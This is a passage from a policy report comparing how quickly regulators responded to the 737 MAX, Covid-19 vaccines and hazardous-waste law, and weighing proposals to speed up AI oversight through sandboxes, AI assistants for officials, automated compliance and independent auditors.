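The FAA had known the software's role for about four months by then, so the long assessment lag in the table was not a wait for basic facts. Before the first crash, however, it lacked important information. According to an inspector general's report summarised in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, Boeing changed MCAS during development and told FAA staff about the change in briefings, but minimised its significance. FAA pilots who flew the aircraft in 2016 knew of the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, as Courthouse News reports. Part of the failure was therefore inside the FAA, much as OpenAI's early warnings in May 2026 did not reach the people who handled the July breach.

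Boeing also did not disclose that a company test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler quotes the House committee's finding that Boeing "was not required to share this information" and that the case supports requiring disclosure. Congress passed such a requirement in December 2020, 26 months after the Lion Air crash.

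Grounding the aircraft was quick, and most of the learning came during the 20 months that the grounding lasted. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency identified seven safety issues through talks with foreign regulators and independent panels, and Boeing submitted new software that uses two flight control computers at once. The FAA could take its time because nobody could fly passengers on the aircraft in the United States until the agency was satisfied. Before the grounding, it had been looking for reasons to stop an aircraft that was already in service.

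### Covid-19 vaccines

A medicines regulator normally waits for a complete file before it starts its assessment. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then has up to 210 days to assess the file, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. In a rolling review, the company instead sends each set of results as soon as it is ready, and the regulator starts assessing the early results while the main trial is still running.

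For BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine, EMA began with laboratory data on 6 October 2020. The companies announced the final trial result on 18 November. On 21 December EMA recommended approval, and the European Commission granted it the same day. If a review takes r days and the regulator can do a fraction f of it before the last evidence arrives, the remaining wait is

(1 − f) · r

EMA's review took 76 days (r), and 43 of them came before the final trial result, so the share done early (f) was 0.57 and the wait after the result was 33 days. EMA still examined the evidence, but it did more than half of the work, measured in days, when it would otherwise have been waiting for the result.

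Rolling review took more staff time because assessors had to read several partial files and revisit earlier conclusions when new data arrived. EMA postponed other activities to free staff for Covid-19 and regards rolling review as a tool for emergencies. An agency that used it for every product would need more staff or build up a backlog elsewhere.

Factors outside the review also did much to speed up the vaccines. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was so widespread that trials gave results quickly.

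Regulators kept learning after approval. EU law requires companies to report serious suspected side effects within 15 days. On 7 April 2021, 68 days after AstraZeneca's vaccine was approved, EMA concluded that unusual blood clots were a possible, very rare side effect. Several countries then restricted the vaccine to older people, who were at less risk from the clots and at more risk from Covid-19.

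### Deadlines that enforce themselves

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to regulate hazardous waste. The EPA issued the first main rules in 1980 and those on land disposal in 1982, partly under court orders. Congress lost patience and in November 1984 passed amendments with 76 deadlines. Eight of them had what lawyers call a "hammer", a default rule that takes effect automatically if the agency is late.

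*An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991) explains how the most important of these provisions worked. For each group of wastes, the EPA had a deadline to set a standard for treating the waste before land disposal. If the EPA missed the deadline, the law would ban all land disposal of that waste, even for companies that had already treated it. Without a legal way to dispose of their waste, many factories would have had to stop production. Porter (1986), then head of the EPA's waste office, called such provisions "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

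GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) counted how many deadlines the EPA had dealt with by April 1988. Two other counts give an idea of what is normal. GAO's *Superfund* (1988) covers a 1986 law on cleaning up old waste sites, and the R Street Institute's count (2018) covers federal agencies in general.

| Deadlines | Record |
|---|---|
| 1984 waste law, with an automatic default rule | 3 of 4 completed by April 1988 |
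| 1984 waste law, without one | 24 of 62 (39%) completed by April 1988 |
| 1986 Superfund law | About half of 87 met or likely to be met |
| US federal agencies, 1995 to 2014 | Estimated at less than half met |

The EPA missed only one default deadline, and only narrowly. It decided 147 of the 150 requests for exemptions, and the temporary exemptions for the other three ended automatically. It issued the rule on solvents and dioxins one day early and the next land disposal rule on the day it was due. The count for deadlines without default rules is also generous because it includes late work, such as the rules on exporting hazardous waste, which came nine months after their deadline.

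Four deadlines is a small sample. If default rules made no difference, four deadlines picked at random from the 66 would include at least three completed ones about 18% of the time. Congress also presumably attached the default rules to its highest priorities, which the EPA might have put first anyway. The later record strengthens the case that default rules made a difference, since Hill reports that the EPA issued all its treatment standards on time. The last rule came out on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline (EPA 1990).

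The EPA was not on time for every waste, however. For two of the groups, missing the deadline brought only milder restrictions until May 1990, which apparently made the EPA less punctual. Its June 1989 rule left some wastes without a standard (EPA 1989, summary), and the agency included such wastes in the final rule a year later.

The best comparison comes from the same law, and involves the same agency and the same kind of rule. The EPA had six months to set a treatment standard for any waste it identified as hazardous after 1984, but Congress attached no default rule. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the agency missed those deadlines. An environmental group sued, and the EPA issued the missing standards between 1991 and 1998, along with revisions that another lawsuit required. This work took years longer than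 the work on rules that had a default.

GAO found that the EPA, in meeting its deadlines, neglected work that had none, such as cleaning up about 2,500 facilities that might be leaking, which it thought could take until 2025. The head of the waste office complained that the deadlines kept her from responding when priorities changed. GAO preferred that the agency set measurable goals and report on them. Even when the EPA met a deadline, companies didn't always have to comply immediately, because the agency could give them up to two more years where there were too few treatment plants. Some companies therefore had until May 1992, seven and a half years after Congress acted.

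### Approving updates in advance

The FDA, which also regulates medical devices, has found a way to avoid reviewing the same product repeatedly. An AI program that looks for tumours in scans may improve every few months as its maker trains it on more images. Normally the maker needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to finish the most common type of review in 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Four such updates a year would keep the product under review almost constantly.

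In a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its original application, the maker describes future changes, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it and passes the tests. A plan might allow retraining for a new brand of scanner, as long as the program misses no more tumours than before. A version that looked for a different disease would still need a new application.

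This shortcut took 68 months to go from an FDA discussion paper, in April 2019, to final guidance for AI devices, in December 2024. In between, the FDA approved an early plan, for software that guides ultrasound scans, in February 2020, and Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. The plans remove the decision lag for each covered update, but these dates do not show whether the updated devices are as safe as ones the FDA reviewed again.

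### What the faster responses had in common

A visible accident helps an institution start learning, because nobody can dispute that a reactor melted or an aircraft crashed. The engineer's warning after Davis-Besse, by contrast, was easy to overlook. But one accident is not always enough. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash.

Mandatory reporting helps regulators understand what happened sooner. Flight recorders are mandatory, and divers recovered the Lion Air jet's data recorder within three days, which is probably why the FAA could name the problem so soon. When companies could choose what to report, as Boeing could with its simulator test, the regulator found out much later.

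Having staff already in place matters at the same stage. The European Medicines Agency could draw on experts in national agencies across the EU, and American crash investigators are on call day and night. A body that starts recruiting after an accident loses months, as the EU's AI Office has found.

The most neglected condition is probably what happens while the institution is still deciding. A vaccine stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so its maker has a strong reason to send data early and answer questions quickly. Under the 1984 waste law, delay would have hurt both industry and the agency, which would have been blamed. After Three Mile Island, most American reactors kept running while their owners worked through the Action Plan, and the work took a long time. Five institutions are too few to separate this effect from the others, but the two sets of waste deadlines differ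 in little besides the consequences of delay.

### How far this carries over to AI

These regulators had a large advantage because what they were studying didn't change. Apart from the repairs, the aircraft that the FAA cleared in November 2020 was the same one it had grounded 20 months earlier. A solvent that was toxic in 1984 was equally toxic in 1990. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in 20 months. Of the full assessments described here, only rolling review would keep up reasonably well, because capability grows about 1.5-fold in the 76 days it takes.

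Rolling review also seems the easiest to copy. A developer could send testers results during training instead of only giving them a finished model shortly before release. This would require testers who can follow several models at once. They would also have to repeat some tests, because a model can gain abilities late in training, while a vaccine's ingredients stay the same throughout its trial.

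Change control plans are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, since nobody can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do. They might work for narrower parts of a system, such as the filter that Anthropic retrained to get Fable 5 back on the market. A regulator could agree with the company beforehand on the minimum share of dangerous requests such a filter must block and the maximum share of harmless ones it may block, and then let the company update it freely within those limits.

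In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) wants Congress to use automatic default rules for AI. Such rules worked for wastes that the EPA had already listed, but most of the worrying capabilities of 2028 are not on anyone's list yet. They resemble the wastes identified after 1984, for which Congress wrote no default. A default for AI would have to cover unknown capabilities, for example by barring the release of any model more capable than those already assessed. That would be far more disruptive than a ban on burying one type of sludge, so legislators might be tempted to postpone it, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

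Many AI harms are also less visible than a crash. Compulsory reporting did not reveal that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among the older patients who took it and individual cases did not stand out. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, 64 months after the FDA had approved it, when a controlled trial revealed the higher risk. The clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine were so unusual that doctors noticed them within weeks. An AI agent breaking into a company would stand out in the same way, but AI incident-reporting duties mostly concern severe and identifiable events, so they would probably miss a harm more like Vioxx's, such as a chatbot making lonely people slightly lonelier.

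AI companies may also not share the nuclear industry's belief that one accident could ruin them all. Character.AI went bankrupt and its competitors kept operating. If a disaster at one developer mainly sends its customers to competitors, those competitors have less reason to pay for an inspection body with as much access as INPO has.

Finally, famous cases are a biased sample. People write about INPO and the Covid-19 vaccines because they went well, and about the 737 MAX because it went terribly. Slow responses to undramatic harms attract less attention. A British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The waste deadlines are better evidence than the other cases because GAO counted all 76 of them, including obscure ones about paint waste and retread tyres.

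## Trials of quicker procedures

Governments and agencies are now trying to speed up AI oversight with supervised test environments, ready-made drafts, rehearsals and AI assistants. They have mostly evaluated these methods by whether companies benefited, whether participants were satisfied, or how much time users thought they had saved. No controlled trial has tested whether any of these methods helps an overseer change its practice faster.

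### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a new product in realistic conditions, under official supervision, before they sell it. Officials see the product while its maker is still working on it, which should shorten the assessment lag. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016 for financial firms, and more than fifty countries now have similar programs.

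*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimates the British sandbox's effect by using the fact that firms entered it in successive groups. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to patent inventions. These outcomes for firms don't show whether FCA staff learned anything or changed a rule.

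The AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. Authorities may not fine participants who follow their guidance in good faith, and participants can use their sandbox documents as evidence of compliance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). In August 2025, only Spain's sandbox was running, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans, according to a count cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The deadline was 2 August 2026, but the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, gives 2 August 2027.

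Spain's AI sandbox started in April 2025 with twelve high-risk systems, and eleven had finished by 12 June 2026, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The Spanish AI regulator, AESIA (2025), published guides based on the work eight months after it started, ten months before the EU cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Companies got practical advice much sooner than they would have from the standards committee alone. The guides don't yet count as institutional learning, because the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 and inspectors haven't yet had a chance to work differently.

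Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, designed its AI Airlock sandbox mainly for its own learning. The first phase ended in March 2025, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) came out more than six months later, with a notice that it was not formal guidance. For the second phase, the agency chose 7 of 51 applicants, whose products included a tool that summarises hospital discharge notes and another that detects genetic eye disease. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) includes an evaluation by an outside research agency, which found that participants were very satisfied and that staff had gained skills. Participants' most consistent complaint was that the programme had produced too little guidance.

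The Airlock wasn't especially quick. After 26 months, its main result was a list of recommendations, many of them addressed to the MHRA. One was to write guidance on predetermined change control plans; the FDA had finished its own guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The Airlock seems to have helped officials understand the products, but that did little to shorten the next step. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing, but the whole engagement with companies lasted only six.

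EU governments want more sandboxes. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes these principles as non-binding, but also as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. The member states agreed on a set of principles 86 days later (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Countries might compete for companies by supervising them lightly, and Marcelin warns that AI providers might seek out the least strict sandbox.

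### Early drafts and rehearsals

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to shorten the slowest part of standard-setting. The agency collects public comments, writes a first draft and offers it to a standards body, which follows its usual procedure of comments and votes. In 2025 NIST published outlines for two zero drafts, one on documenting AI models and datasets and one on testing.

Starting from an early text could save a lot of time. The European standard EN 18286 took 41 months, 29 of them to reach a draft fit for public enquiry. If an early text had halved that stage, the EU could have cited the standard in the summer of 2025, a year before the high-risk rules were originally due. But the committee's members probably spent much of that time reaching agreement, and a ready-made text speeds that up only if they like it. The committee already had an early text of a kind in ISO/IEC 42001, which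 the Commission rejected. Whoever writes the first draft also gains influence over the result. There is no controlled comparison of standards begun with and without a zero draft.

In a tabletop exercise, officials and companies talk through an invented emergency and work out who would contact whom. CISA held its first on AI in June 2024 with more than 50 participants, and a second that September with about 150. In January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. The exercises may have shortened later delays in detection and assessment, but CISA did not measure this.

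In the three simulation workshops in the MHRA's second phase, developers, officials and other experts worked through hypothetical cases, such as a note-taking program for doctors that starts to influence diagnosis and so needs stricter regulation. Most participants valued the discussion, though some found it too theoretical or dominated by people who knew the regulations well.

A proper trial of such exercises would be cheap. An agency could randomly split officials into two groups, let only one rehearse, then give both the same invented incident and record how long each group took and how many mistakes it made. The trial would still test behaviour in a game, without the lawyers and ministers who slow down a real case.

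### AI assistants for officials and lawyers

In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. Nobody timed their work, but the users estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on average, which newspapers reported as two weeks a year. The Department for Business and Trade studied its own 1,000-licence pilot more closely, comparing users with non-users on a few observed tasks. Copilot helped with written summaries, but users analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive.

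Self-reports can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 programming tasks. Experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025 and much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is a good reason to distrust surveys.

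Randomised trials in law give more encouraging results. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 law students four tasks and let them use GPT-4 on some. GPT-4 cut the time taken by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, and improved quality only slightly. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), found productivity gains on five of six tasks, but one of the two tools tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, also introduced some invented material. Neither trial involved regulators or judges, whose decisions can be appealed.

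Even a small saving could matter to an overloaded office. Suppose the 26-minute saving is real and staff spend all of it on cases, which raises capacity by about 6%. In the queue model, an office that can complete 10 reviews a month and receives 9.5 has a mean delay of two months. With 6% more capacity, the delay falls to less than one month. But companies have AI assistants too, and if they send in 6% more work, the delay returns to almost two months.

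*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many policymakers and analysts have also begun to score AI bills with commercial chatbots, and that the results vary with the prompt and the model. The paper's tool uses published criteria to measure how strongly a bill emphasises goals such as safety or competition. It could help a legislator sort through hundreds of bills, but it doesn't estimate whether any of them would work.

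An overseer that relies on such models also depends on the companies it oversees. A European regulator using Claude Fable 5 to read companies' filings would have lost access to it for 19 days in June 2026 because of an American order. The AI Office would also have a conflict of interest if it used one of Anthropic's models to assess Anthropic's documents.

### Does human review become the bottleneck?

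Even if AI makes drafts and analyses quick to produce, people still have to check them. The best data on what happens then come from a software company, not a government. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

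| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Reviewers left about as many reviews with comments as before and twice as many approvals without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to acceptance. The company met its target by letting much of the work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

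Quality did not visibly suffer, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, though that measure misses hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company did not assign AI at random. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 1.5 times, but they could not tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. The effect on reviewers matters more for overseers, and the evidence for it is one company's trend over time.

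Other evidence supports this, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users may explain it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review.

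A public authority has less freedom to do this, because an official usually has to answer for each decision. If AI triples the number of draft assessments, either that official's queue grows or, less noticeably, the official reads less of each one. The MHRA found in the second phase that people tend to check an AI system less carefully once it has proved accurate, so human sign-off may become a weaker check each year even if the procedure stays the same.

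### Automated compliance

AI could also shorten the implementation lag by making rules cheaper to follow. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that future systems will be able to run safety tests, write transparency reports and notify regulators of incidents. Legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a mechanism the article calls an "automatability trigger".

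Its example is a law against exporting powerful models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to

- wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones,
- be available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model, and
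- produce a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how demanding the idea is. To demonstrate a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a test would have to catch 299 dangerous models in a row. Far fewer exist, so testers would need artificial stand-ins. False alarms would also be common if dangerous models are rare. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, about half of those flagged would be harmless.

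Unlike the other procedures described here, a trigger would take effect sooner if AI progress accelerated. It would also spare legislators a second vote. But AI may gain the dangerous ability before there is a test for it, and the law would then exist but apply to no one. The article acknowledges this, and also that AI can't speed up tasks that need a person's judgment, physical security or a fixed waiting period. AI could not shorten a 90-day consultation, for example.

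The article also suggests inspecting companies less often if they use an approved compliance system. A company could abuse this by feeding the system misleading data, and if several companies bought the same system, it would miss the same problems at all of them. Nobody has tested an automatability trigger in practice.

### The proposals of late 2026

Several American politicians proposed faster procedures in the autumn. Kornbluh summarises them and adds her own. Nobody has tried any of these procedures on AI, though evidence from other fields supports some of their parts.

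**Automatic default rules.** To shorten the decision lag, Kornbluh would have default rules take effect whenever a new expert agency missed its deadlines, as in the hazardous waste law. Part of her reasoning is that Congress should leave less to agencies' discretion now that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. The danger is that a bad rule could take effect quickly, since a default applies even if nobody has worked out whether it suits current AI models. An agency could also avoid the default by issuing a weak rule on the last day.

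**A six-month deadline for hazard levels.** Senator Mark Kelly proposes giving NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define and publish levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, much as US health officials do for laboratories that handle germs. This would shorten the assessment and decision lags, but the length of tasks that models can complete would still almost triple in those six months if it doubles every four.

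NIST met a 270-day deadline for its generative AI profile, but Kelly's deadline is a third shorter and the task involves more agencies. A normal 90-day comment period would take half of the available time. If the agencies cut the consultation, they would probably borrow hazard levels from the companies' own safety frameworks, which have the only detailed ones available. That would be quick, but the regulated companies would in effect write much of the first draft.

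Under a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, the government would pick the testers for a model, and they would examine it before its developer released it or used it widely in-house. Companies now decide which outsiders get access to an unreleased model and for how long. Guaranteed access would shorten the assessment lag, and requiring tests before broad internal use would cover models that most current rules miss.

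One good experiment supports assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and subjected them to surprise re-checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what assignment alone would achieve. It also didn't measure speed.

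Assignment also moves some of the risk of capture from the company to the government. An administration could reject testers because of a past employer, as it may have done with CAISI's director Collin Burns. There may also be too few testers. Nearly eight models are released each month, and if each needed two weeks of one team's time, four teams would have almost no time for anything else.

**Continuous licensed auditors.** An expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously. This would help detection most. An auditor already at OpenAI might have connected the May 2026 warnings with the July breach, or might have been as badly informed as the staff who handled the breach.

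Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require developers to hire independent auditors and that California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. If companies choose and pay the auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, the auditors have a reason to please them. Auditors who spend years working in a company's building could also become inclined to please it. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law and answers to a government agency.

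Auditors would also need AI to read the records, since a large developer's agents produce far more of them than people can read. The developer's own monitoring system is the easiest to use, but it may miss the same problems the developer missed. Auditors could use a rival's model as a second check, but that would give a competitor's product access to the company's most secret files. Running an open-weight model on separate computers would avoid both problems, but that model would be several months behind the newest systems it was checking.
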